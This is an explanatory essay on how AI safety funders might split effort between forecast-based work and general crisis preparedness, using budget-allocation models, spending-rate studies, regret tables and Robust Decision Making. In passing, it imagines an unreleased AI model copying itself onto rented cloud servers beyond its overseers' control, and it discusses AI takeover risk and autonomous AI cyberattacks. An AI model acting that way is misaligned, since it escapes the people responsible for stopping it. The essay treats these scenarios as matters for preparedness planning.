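# Dividing AI safety effort between plans based on trends and preparation for unforeseen events

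## Trends, events and the two ways of preparing

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction, or acting against the wishes of the people running them. Foundations, AI companies and governments pay for most of the work. None of them has the money, staff or authority to prepare for everything, and much of what they prepare for does not exist yet. They base some of their effort on forecasts of measurable quantities, such as the computing power that goes into the largest models or the date when AI will reach some level of skill. They put the rest into building capacity that would help in many emergencies, without forecasting which one will happen.

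Suppose a foundation has $10 million left for the year and two proposals to consider. One team wants to build evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves) for AI systems that can carry out a six-month research project unaided. The team expects such systems in 2028 and has timed its hiring to match. The other proposal is for a response team of a dozen engineers, lawyers and former officials with no fixed task, who would run exercises, keep up contacts in companies and ministries, and respond to whatever goes wrong.

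The evaluations will miss the first releases if the expected systems appear in 2027, and may be designed for a kind of model that nobody builds any more if the systems don't appear until 2032. The response team does not depend on the date, but it could wait years for a serious call, or get one that its members lack the skills to answer. How the foundation should divide its effort depends a good deal on how far it should trust the forecast of 2028, and that depends on what kind of thing is being forecast.

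### Trends and events

A trend is an aggregate that changes fairly smoothly, usually because it combines so many separate decisions that no single one affects it much. Worldwide sales of AI chips are an example. An event is a single occurrence, and nobody can forecast well when it will happen, what form it will take or who will cause it. Examples include the theft of a model, a sudden export ban, and a cyberattack that an AI system carries out on its own.

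Even smooth quantities drift away from forecasts, and there is a useful account of how fast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put themselves in the past, forecast the costs of 53 technologies from the data available then, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Their basic model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost, *y*, changes by a constant amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock *n*:

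*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

The shocks accumulate, because a bad year leaves the cost higher from then on. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation *K*, and the forecaster estimates the drift from *m* past yearly changes, then the error τ years ahead has variance *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*). The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated drift. With ten past yearly changes, the typical error ten years ahead is a little over four times the typical error one year ahead.

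The slopes differ enormously between technologies. After inflation, the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while the price of coal showed no long-term trend over 150 years. Some series also had structural breaks, where the slope itself changed, but Farmer and Lafond found these too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. Their finding is encouraging for planning based on trends, but it concerns unit costs, and dollars per watt have a steadier meaning than scores on an AI test.

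Many of the questions planners care about depend on both a trend and an event. One example is when anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as today's best private ones. *Data Insights*, from the research group Epoch AI, put open-weight models, which anyone can download, six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in October 2026. But a company must also decide to publish such a model, and the lag across past releases is a weak guide to that decision.

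The essay *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, accepts that straight lines on graphs often continue for another year or two. It objects that planners mostly want to know what happens in the world when the line reaches a given height, which the graph doesn't show. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) reproduces a forecast that illustrates this, a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI systems could and couldn't do. The table omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering, the abilities that stood out by 2025.

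A survey of 421 forecasters gives a rough test of the distinction between trends and events. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the year-end score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They gave a 40% chance to a similar rise for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, which the question had not allowed for. These results don't clearly show that trends are easier to forecast than events. An event rated at 30% should happen fairly often, and the forecasters badly underestimated the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies, which looked like a smooth trend. They expected it to reach $16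 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

### Three quantities planners use

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. An outsider can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the running time. For example, a hundred thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, through more and better chips and longer training. This regular growth has made the measure attractive to lawmakers, some of whom attach legal duties to models above a compute threshold. But compute is only an input, and Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*,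 points out that recent gains have also come from work done after the main training run and from running models for longer when they answer. A rule based only on training scale will therefore miss part of the change.

A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. Someone might put 10% on 2028 or earlier, 50% on 2034 or earlier and 90% on 2055 or earlier. In conversation they will probably just say "2034", which leaves out most of this information. The stated level matters as much as the date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. These levels sound similar, but the dates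 are 69 years apart. The report rates compute trends as a highly robust signal and specific date predictions as a weak one, because nobody has a track record of forecasting a one-time event that has not happened. The ratings are judgements of how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate it is.

A model's *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluation organization METR, is the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on a collection of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds half the time at jobs that take a skilled person ten hours, though the model itself may need twenty minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*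 also gives horizons at 80% reliability, which are shorter. The headline numbers mostly describe software work and don't generalize well to other kinds of work. In a January note, METR (2026) gave error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, wider for the best models, and reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model must look at a screen and operate a computer.

The foundation's "2028" draws on all of this. The evaluation team presumably took the trend in time horizons, assumed that compute and the other inputs will keep growing, and estimated when AI will be able to complete six-month projects. A research project is not a software task with a checkable answer, so the last step is a guess about what a given time horizon will mean for research.

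### Predict then act, or monitor and adapt

The familiar way to plan, which planners call "predict, then act", is to forecast future conditions and choose whatever does best under the forecast. A planner can weigh options against a whole timeline rather than a single date, but the timeline has to be trustworthy. In *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, a training video on climate planning, Lempert and Miro say the approach works well when uncertainties are small and can fail when they are deep. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses "deep" for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. The arrival of advanced AI seems uncertain in all three ways.

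Under "monitor and adapt", the planner picks first steps that do tolerably well in many futures, writes down the assumptions they rest on, and chooses signposts that would show an assumption failing. The planner also prepares a response to each signpost in advance and reviews the whole plan on a schedule. A predict-then-act foundation would estimate the chance that the six-month systems arrive in 2028, compare the expected benefit of the two proposals, and pay for the better one. A foundation using monitor and adapt might pay for a small group of test-builders now and hold back the rest of the $10 million. It might agree beforehand to release that money to the evaluations if time horizons jumped suddenly, or to the response team if there were a serious incident at a lab. Holding money back has option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known, but the money funds no work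 in the meantime.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that governments mostly prepare for AI by predicting and then acting. Officials rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top of the list. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000, and a novel AI emergency could easily be one of them. Mengesha and colleagues consider if-then commitments a partial solution. These are promises to take a stated protective measure if a stated capability is observed, so they specify who does what without fixing a date.

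Watching and adjusting works only if the signal comes before the harm, people agree that they have seen it, and they then act. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems have already passed milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and that none of them alone changed policy dramatically. They want indicators to structure regular reassessment and are wary of treating them as trip wires that set off a fixed response.

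The approach still requires forecasting, since somebody has to decide which signposts to watch. In *Driving in the Dark*, a study of American defense planning, Danzig (2011) recommends forecasting as well as possible while designing equipment and procedures on the assumption that the forecast will fail. His example is the armored vehicles that the Pentagon designed for a war with the Soviet Union and then sent to Iraq and Afghanistan, where roadside bombs were a main threat. He also doubts that planning across a range of scenarios solves the problem, because what actually happens may fall outside that range.

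### Short timelines and trend-based planning

Trend-based planning means committing effort according to a forecast of a measurable quantity. The forecast date for advanced AI can be early or late. A ministry that expands doctoral training slowly because it expects human-level AI around 2047 is planning on a trend, and so is a foundation that buys tests for 2028.

People can also agree about the trends but disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They differ crucially on how much a rising benchmark score counts as progress towards human-level AI, not just on how fast scores will rise. In the forecasting survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Accurately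 predicting next year's scores is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's timeline is right.

Event-robust preparation means building capacity that is useful across many possible events without forecasting which will occur or when. Someone with short timelines may want more of it. She might put 60% on human-level AI within four years but have no idea which company will build it, what will go wrong first or which government will react, and she would have little time to improvise. Sarma and colleagues recommend contingency plans for near-term scenarios on similar grounds, noting that defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They add that on the shortest credible timelines many of these preparations would not be ready in time, so someone who expects human-level AI by 2028 has reason to prefer a team that can start in the spring to an institute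 that needs five years.

The distinction between trend-based planning and event-robust preparation is not sharp. A general ability to evaluate AI systems is useful in almost any future, and Sarma and colleagues list it among their "robust-across-scenarios" investments. A test suite built for one expected skill level depends more on a forecast of when AI systems will reach that level. A response team is useful only in events that its members could do something about.

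### What each actor can move, and how fast

Funders control money and when it is released. A board can redirect uncommitted money within weeks if its members are willing to meet, but grants already promised usually tie up funds for a year or more. The research programs and researchers that the money supports take years to mature, so a reserve can be used quickly only if a competent group already exists to receive it.

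AI labs control staff, compute and the decision to release a model. Managers can move engineers between projects in weeks and can probably reassign chips already in use within days. Adding compute takes much longer. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, Epoch AI estimates, so a lab that breaks ground in December 2026 gets its site around the start of 2029. Even a lab that would rather watch and adjust has to forecast its needs that far ahead. Compute is also expensive. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Labs can change release decisions fastest. They can postpone a launch the evening before, or cut off access to a model that runs on their own servers, but they cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them.

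Governments can pass laws, issue orders and run standing agencies. Legislation is the slowest of these to change, but some statutes include faster ways to update the rules. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) lists those in the European Union's AI Act, which include delegated and implementing acts (rules made under powers the Act grants), technical standards and a code of practice. Executive orders can be issued and revoked more quickly. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI put several agencies to work at once, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Programs that pay people take years of legislative and administrative work, and Sarma and colleagues warn that unemployment insurance and retraining must be in place before AI displaces workers on a large scale.

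Legal authority also has to be in place before an event. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for responding, and what legal powers that agency would need to stop the model. If no law lets the agency order a cloud company to shut the machines down, its officials will not get one passed while the model is running.

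## Models for dividing a budget when the arrival date is uncertain

The foundation with $10 million left for the year has so far planned around one date, 2028. Suppose its board replaces that date with a simple timeline that assigns probabilities to two scenarios: human-level AI arrives early, by 2030, or late, after 2030. Much of the work that would help in one scenario is of little use in the other, as with the evaluations timed for 2028. For instance, a doctoral program that opens in 2027 will have no graduates in 2029. Several models take the probabilities as given and calculate how to divide the budget between the scenarios.

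### Equal value from the last dollar

Write *p*ᵢ for the probability of scenario *i*, *x*ᵢ for the money spent on it, and *k*ᵢ for its leverage, meaning how much good a given percentage increase in effort does if that scenario comes about. If the function *f* describes how returns diminish as spending grows, the expected value of a plan is

*V* = Σ *p*ᵢ *k*ᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ)

and the *x*ᵢ must add up to the budget *B*. Imagine that the last dollar aimed at early arrival has a higher expected value than the last dollar aimed at late arrival. The board can then do better by moving a dollar from late to early. Each move narrows the gap, because returns fall where spending rises and recover where it shrinks. The board should stop when the last dollar has the same expected value in both places:

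*p*₁ *k*₁ *f*′(*x*₁) = *p*₂ *k*₂ *f*′(*x*₂)

With logarithmic returns, *f*(*x*) = ln *x* and *f*′(*x*) = 1/*x*, so *p*ᵢ*k*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ must be equal across scenarios. Each scenario's share of the budget is then proportional to its probability times its leverage:

*x*ᵢ / *B* = *p*ᵢ*k*ᵢ / Σ *p*ⱼ*k*ⱼ

Suppose early arrival has probability 0.4 and leverage 2, and late arrival has probability 0.6 and leverage 1. The products are 0.8 and 0.6, so early arrival gets 0.8/1.4 of the $10 million, or about $5.7 million. If the board cuts its early probability to 0.2, the products become 0.4 and 0.8, and the early share falls to a third. If the board instead keeps the original probabilities and swaps the two leverages, the early share falls to a quarter.

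| Early probability | Early leverage | Late leverage | Early share | Late share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 25% | 75% |

Moderate mistakes in the probabilities cause fairly small losses. If the correct probability of early arrival is 0.2 and the board divides its money as if it were 0.4, it does as well as a board that used the correct probability but had about 11% less money.

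The formula depends heavily on logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) defends this assumption for problems of unknown difficulty. A planner who doesn't know whether a problem needs ten researcher-years or ten thousand might give each tenfold range the same probability. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then adds as much chance of success as going from 100 to 1,000. Cotton-Barratt warns that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the conclusions substantially. For example, if returns follow the square root of spending, the shares are proportional to the squares of the products, and early arrival gets 64% in the first case instead of 57%.

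The assumption fails more badly when a project includes a large, predictable amount of work. The Global Priorities Project, a group with which Cotton-Barratt was affiliated, gives the example of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and a routine part known to need 1,000 units of work. Any effort below 1,000 units has no chance of success. The logarithmic formula always gives an unlikely scenario some money, but a small share may not pay for a team large enough to achieve anything.

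### Direct work now or later

The formula treats every dollar as available today and equally useful whenever the board spends it. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) examines how the value of work depends on when it is done. Existential risks threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of one kind of AI may learn that a different kind matters more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

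Other work is more valuable when done early. Changing a field's direction prevents more wasted effort the sooner it happens, and earlier training is useful for more years. Recruitment can compound, and Ord suggested that an hour of early movement building might well produce a hundred hours of later work. He also considered serial depth, the need to finish one stage of research before starting the next. He was least sure of this factor, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

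Ord concluded that the field should spend the next decade mostly on setting direction, building skills and growing, and leave most direct research on particular risks for the decades after that. He took his dates from a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers. His recommendation therefore depends on the timeline and changes as the date approaches. On his schedule, the decade for building up the field ended in 2024.

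Cotton-Barratt argued that direct work now is a hedge against AI arriving early, a reason that Ord had missed and accepted in a postscript. One more researcher makes a larger difference if AI arrives soon, because far fewer people will have worked on its safety than if it arrives late.

Cotton-Barratt put this into a model. Let *S* be the problem of AI that arrives within 20 years and *L* the problem of AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The value of a little extra work on *S*, relative to the same work on *L*, is

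*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)

Here *p* is probability, *n* (the nearsightedness factor) is how relevant present work will prove, and *r* is the total effort each problem will have received by the time it needs a solution. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product of these medians is 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though early arrival was much less likely.

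A second model makes the opposite extreme assumption, that work attracts more work. A 1% boost to a field today leaves it permanently 1% larger, and with logarithmic returns that boost is worth the same whenever AI arrives. The only effort that matters to the comparison is therefore the effort already spent on each problem. The median estimate was that *L* had received three times as much as *S*, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so under this model work on late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival.

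Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and took the results as weak support for more work on early arrival. The individual estimates varied too much to support a much stronger conclusion. In the first model, the product ranges from about 0.12 using all the lowest answers to about 153 using all the highest.

Suppose the foundation will receive another $10 million in 2031, which can only help if AI arrives late. With a 0.2 probability of early arrival and leverages of 2 for early and 1 for late, the formula gives early arrival a third of the combined $20 million, or $6.7 million. All of that has to come from this year's $10 million, so early arrival's share of the present budget doubles from 33% to 67%.

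### How fast to spend

A foundation with an endowment also has to decide how much to spend this year and how much to invest. The essay *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives a simple model. In it, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and the rest earns a return. Everyone dies if artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that roughly matches people in every area) arrives before donors have paid for enough research. If they have paid for enough by then, humanity survives and the remaining money still does some good.

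With a median arrival date of 2050, the best schedule for spending peaks at about 3% of capital a year. With a median ten years away, it starts at 5% a year, and with a median a century away, the donors spend nothing for the first 50 years. These rates are low because the model assumes that leftover money keeps its value. An earlier version assumed it would be worthless, and the best schedule used much more of the budget each decade, in some conditions all of it.

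Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a much more detailed model. A single funder controls all the money and divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers. Returns diminish steeply, so doubling the yearly research budget makes the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast. Influence fades, with a half-life of about three years, and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The funder picks the schedule that maximizes

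*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) *Q*(*t*) e^(−*dt*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t* and *Q*(*t*) is the chance that things go well if it does. *Q* is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra preparation does little at first, a lot in the middle, and little again once success is likely. The discount rate *d*, set at 2% a year, covers other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

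The best spending rate for the 2020s ranges from about 5% to 35% of capital a year. It is highest when the median arrival date is 2030 and the safety problem is hard. If the problem is hard but the median is 2050, the best rate is near 5%, because a funder still on the flat lower part of the S-curve does better to let its money grow first. With a 2040 median and medium difficulty, the rate is about 12%. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders concerned with AI risk were actually spending at most 3%.

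All these results use a single guess for each input. In November 2022 Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs from probability distributions, and used it to compare simple spending schedules. The best fixed rate was 4 to 6% of capital a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best schedule was about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. The model starts with $4 billion of capital for AI safety, of which 4 to 6% is $160 million to $240 million a year.

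The 4 to 6% figure deserves only moderate weight. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he thought about each of his estimates for at least five minutes, but sometimes no more. The simulation used few samples. The model also assumes that the funder cannot delay AGI, and it handles safety research by outsiders poorly, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. It includes a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows the date and can spend part of its remaining money. Cook later accepted Phil Trammell's objection that the model handles this period wrongly, but had not recomputed the results. The simulation allows for fire-alarm spending, so the mistake may also affect the 4 to 6% figure. Cook's guess has since moved towards more aggressive giving.

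Much larger disagreements remain. In the 2026 Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss keeping most philanthropic money until AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. They think that investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that donors could hire AI workers in place of scarce people. They also raise several objections, including that new donors may crowd out the old ones and that philanthropy may need real-world learning that no amount of AI labor can speed up. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

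*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from the funding platform Manifund, says MacAskill estimates that a large donor might give away 5% of its budget before the end of 2029, and proposes 30 to 50% instead. Its main argument is that many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow along with that of a donor who waits. A billion dollars might be half of a year's funding now. After growing tenfold, it could be $10 billion in a year when others give a trillion, or about 1%. This is Cotton-Barratt's *r* again, since with logarithmic returns a donation's effect depends on its size relative to everyone else's. The reply adds that organizations need years to work out what to do and earn trust, and that donors learn only by giving and checking the results.

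The objection is strongest against a donor whose investments rise and fall with everyone else's. It is weaker if most of the new AI fortunes go to other causes, and nobody knows yet whether they will.

### Whether early arrival gives more leverage

The early share in the worked example is high partly because early arrival has a leverage of 2. People who favor planning for short timelines give several reasons for a number like that. Early arrival is neglected, since only people who are already in the field, or can join it quickly, can do anything about AI that arrives in 2028. It may also carry most of the risk, even if catastrophe is unlikely overall, because governments and labs would have had the least time to prepare. And it is easier to switch from short projects to long ones than the reverse, because a team that prepared for 2040 cannot get the years back if AI arrives in 2028.

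The formula already accounts for neglect, because dividing by *x*ᵢ makes money more valuable where there is little of it. A planner who doubles the leverage of early arrival because that scenario is neglected, and also counts the future money that only late arrival can use, counts neglect twice.

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a research note from January 2026, compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It leaves aside how likely each date is and defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if that date is right, which is a broader definition than the formula's. For work against an AI takeover, this impact is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The usual arguments for focusing on short timelines concern only the risk reduction.

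Two contributors estimated how good the future would be if AI did not take over, on a scale where 0 is the value after an AI takeover and 1 is the best achievable outcome. One gave 0.21 for arrival in 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other gave 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The 2027 figures are lower than those for 2035 mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2045 figures are lower mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then. On these numbers, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point does about 30 to 50% more good in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario.

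Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately clear that bar, and so should concentrate on short timelines. It advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, because a field short of skilled people cannot make good use of tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. It tentatively favors dates around 2045 for work that would improve the future if no takeover happens, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, because it expects the chance of having avoided a takeover to be higher by then.

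The two contributors' estimates differ by a factor of three to five, and Forethought concedes that the same exercise on another day could have ranked short timelines first. The method is more useful than the figures because it requires a planner to consider what a success would be worth as well as how easy it would be to achieve. The advice to funders also depends on their size, since a foundation with $10 million and a group ready to start building tests has little trouble spending its money quickly.

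Another weakness of the argument about pivoting is that some work for late arrival has to start early. Forethought's examples include supporting candidates for junior political offices, who may need a decade to reach senior ones, and building a community of AI safety researchers in China. Because growth compounds, a new field that grows by 20% a year will be 42% smaller at every later date if it starts three years late. The risk of finishing too late is also often smaller than it feels. If there is a 40% chance that AI arrives before a five-year project produces results, the project keeps 60% of its expected value. It is still the better choice if, when finished in time, it would do more than about 1.7 times as much good as a quick project that produces results either way.

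But some opportunities expire early. The essay *We need unhobbled donors* argued in 2026 that a dollar given that year could buy things that a dollar given in 2028 could not, because candidates were running in the midterm elections, which are now over, and the Trump administration was still forming its position on AI.

### Specialists and the field as a whole

A person cannot give 57% of a career to one decade and 43% to another. Some people in AI safety conclude that individuals and small organizations should pick a date, plan to finish their part of the work by then, and leave hedging to large funders. Others object that people who plan around one date start to treat it as certain. They may take risks that make sense only if AI arrives in 2028, such as alienating political contacts or publicly predicting a disaster. If it doesn't arrive then, the damage affects everyone else in the field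 too.

The formula supports specialization as long as someone tracks total spending across the field. Suppose other funders already spend $60 million on early arrival and $30 million on late arrival, and the right split is 57 to 43. A foundation with $10 million should then put all of it into late arrival, bringing the field to 60 and 40, rather than dividing it 57 to 43. But if four foundations of the same size each do this without coordinating, late arrival ends up with $70 million out of $130 million, when it should have $56 million. Cook and Corlouer avoid the problem by assuming a single funder. A real foundation has to find out what the others are doing and guess how they will respond.

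Cotton-Barratt also preferred a portfolio of separate efforts to a single strategy meant to handle both early and late arrival. A specialist can make assumptions that a generalist can't, such as that the first dangerous systems will work much like present ones. The drawback is the damage from overconfidence, which a funder can reduce by asking each grantee what happens to the project, and to everyone else's reputation, if the assumed arrival date is wrong.

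### Errors in the timeline and events outside it

Errors in the timeline carry over into all of these models. Doubling the early probability by mistake did limited harm in the worked example, but nearly ruling out a scenario does far more. If the board gives early arrival a probability of 0.02 when it should be 0.4, it spends 4% of its money there instead of 57%, and does only as well as a correctly informed board with about 70% less money. Such an error can come from the mathematics rather than from anyone's judgement. Cook and Corlouer fit a smooth curve through two points on the user's timeline, and because the curve starts at zero, it gives the next few years very little probability. They note that giving those years more weight would raise early spending in a second version of their model.

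Even an accurate forecast of when AGI will arrive would not have warned the organizations expecting money from Sam Bankman-Fried that his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, would go bankrupt in November 2022. The capital figures that Cook and Corlouer published the month before included $17 billion of his, more than half of the wealth they counted across the effective altruism movement, a major source of money for AI safety.

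The foundation's second proposal, the response team with no fixed task, doesn't fit either. To give it a share, the board would need a probability and a leverage for each emergency the team might face, but the team is meant for emergencies nobody can list. Cook and Corlouer account for unknown dangers only in the discount rate, as a yearly chance that all the work comes to nothing. A higher discount rate favors spending sooner, so in their model a funder who expects more surprises should keep a smaller reserve.

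## Methods for choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

All the budget models start from a probability, and a rough one is often enough. On some questions, the foundation's board doesn't have even that. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely it is that someone will steal a leading AI model next year. Two well-informed advisers might still put the probability of early arrival at 10% and 70% after a day of argument. The board could average their estimates and plan for 40%, but neither adviser believes that figure.

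The board then faces deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) took the phrase from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow, and in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* they defined it as RAND still does. A forecast can cover a wide range of outcomes without being deeply uncertain. If both advisers accepted a 40% chance of early arrival, the board could put that number in the formula. The choice is harder when the advisers disagree about mechanisms, such as whether automating AI research would sharply accelerate progress or run into a shortage of chips. They may also disagree about what counts as success. A slow rollout under tight state control might look safe to one adviser and disastrous to the other.

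When probabilities can't be trusted, standard analysis tends to go wrong in one of two ways, according to Lempert and colleagues. Either the parties can't agree on assumptions and the process stalls, or they agree and get a plan that works well only if those assumptions are right. The alternative is to look for a robust plan, one that does reasonably well compared with the other options across a wide range of futures and under several views of what matters.

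### A regret table

Suppose the board can give all $10 million to the evaluations timed for 2028 (all-trend), give it all to the response team (all-event), or split it between the two (mixed). It considers three futures. The trend may hold, with the systems arriving in 2028 as forecast; it may run fast, with the systems arriving in 2027; or an unforeseen shock may occur, such as the theft of a model. The payoffs below are illustrative, in arbitrary units of benefit.

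| Plan | Trend holds | Trend runs fast | Shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-trend | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| All-event | 50 | 55 | 70 |
| Mixed | 80 | 50 | 45 |

Regret is the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved. For plan *j* in future *f*,

Regret(*j*, *f*) = max over all plans *j*′ of Performance(*j*′, *f*) − Performance(*j*, *f*)

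If the shock comes, the best plan scores 70 and the all-trend plan scores 10, so the all-trend plan has a regret of 60. Subtracting each plan's score from the best score in the same column gives a second table, which shows every plan's regret.

| Plan | Trend holds | Trend runs fast | Shock | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-trend | 0 | 25 | 60 | 60 |
| All-event | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Mixed | 20 | 5 | 25 | 25 |

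The mixed plan's worst regret is half that of the all-event plan, though it is not the best choice in any single future. The statistician L. J. Savage proposed choosing the plan with the smallest worst regret, as a rule of thumb for groups that are vague about the probabilities. By that rule, the board should split its money.

Other rules can lead to different choices. A board that wanted the highest guaranteed payoff would choose the all-event plan, whose payoff is never below 50. A board that gave the three futures equal probabilities would find the all-event and mixed plans tied at 58.3. A board that sets probabilities aside therefore still has to decide whether it cares more about bad outcomes or missed opportunities.

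Often the board will trust probabilities a little. Suppose it can rule out a fast trend, and the chance of a shock is *p*. The expected payoffs are then

- all-trend: 100 − 90*p*
- mixed: 80 − 35*p*
- all-event: 50 + 20*p*

The all-trend plan is best when *p*, the probability of the shock, is below about 0.36, the mixed plan is best from there to about 0.55, and the all-event plan is best above that. Advisers who estimate *p* at 0.40 and 0.50 don't need to resolve their disagreement, since both should choose the mixed plan. If their estimates are 0.10 and 0.70, they should choose different plans, so the disagreement is worth more of the board's time.

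### Robust Decision Making

A real decision involves far more than three possible futures. Robust Decision Making is a method for comparing plans by computer across hundreds or thousands of futures and using the cases where plans fail to design better ones.

Analysts begin by sorting what they know into four categories, each labeled with a letter. X stands for the uncertainties that planners can't control, which for the foundation would include the arrival date and the chance of a theft. L stands for the policy levers available in the near term, which would be the grants the foundation could make. R stands for the relationships that connect actions to results, such as how much each grant reduces harm. M stands for the measures by which different people would judge those results, which might include both lives saved and how widely power remains spread.

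The analysts then write a program that can generate any combination of these assumptions. It looks like an ordinary forecasting model, but they use it to produce a variety of futures. Lempert and colleagues would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters, because people can strike out the impossible ones when they see them.

Next the analysts choose a promising plan, calculate its regret in many futures under each measure, and have the computer search for the futures where it does worst. They look at those failures, change the plan and search again.

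Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century, using a simple model of a world divided into a rich North and a poor South. The fixed policies, from keeping current policy to a crash effort against pollution, all failed in some plausible futures. The analysts then tried No Increase, a policy with a target of no increase in emissions intensity by 2010. The computer found a future in which nature was resilient and growth was fast, but cutting pollution in the South was extremely expensive. Holding the South to its target in that future wrecked its economy. On a worldwide measure of human development and environmental quality, No Increase scored −7 while the best policy for that future scored 6, a regret of 13.

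The analysts' next policy, Safety Valve, kept the target but relaxed it whenever the yearly cost went above 1% of GDP. It did much better in futures where the target was expensive. Its worst case was a future in which people were very sensitive to pollution and waves of epidemics followed. Safety Valve scored −10 in that future, while the best available policy scored −2.

No further redesign within the model removed this weakness, so the analysts asked how likely such futures would have to be before a planner should choose something else. They generated 2,278 futures, and Safety Valve had high regret in 51 of them. They found the policy that did best on average in those 51, then compared the two policies' expected regret while varying φ, the odds of a future where Safety Valve fails relative to one where it succeeds:

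*E*ⱼ = (*N*ₛ*E*ⱼ,ₛ + φ*N*ꜰ*E*ⱼ,ꜰ) / (*N*ₛ + φ*N*ꜰ)

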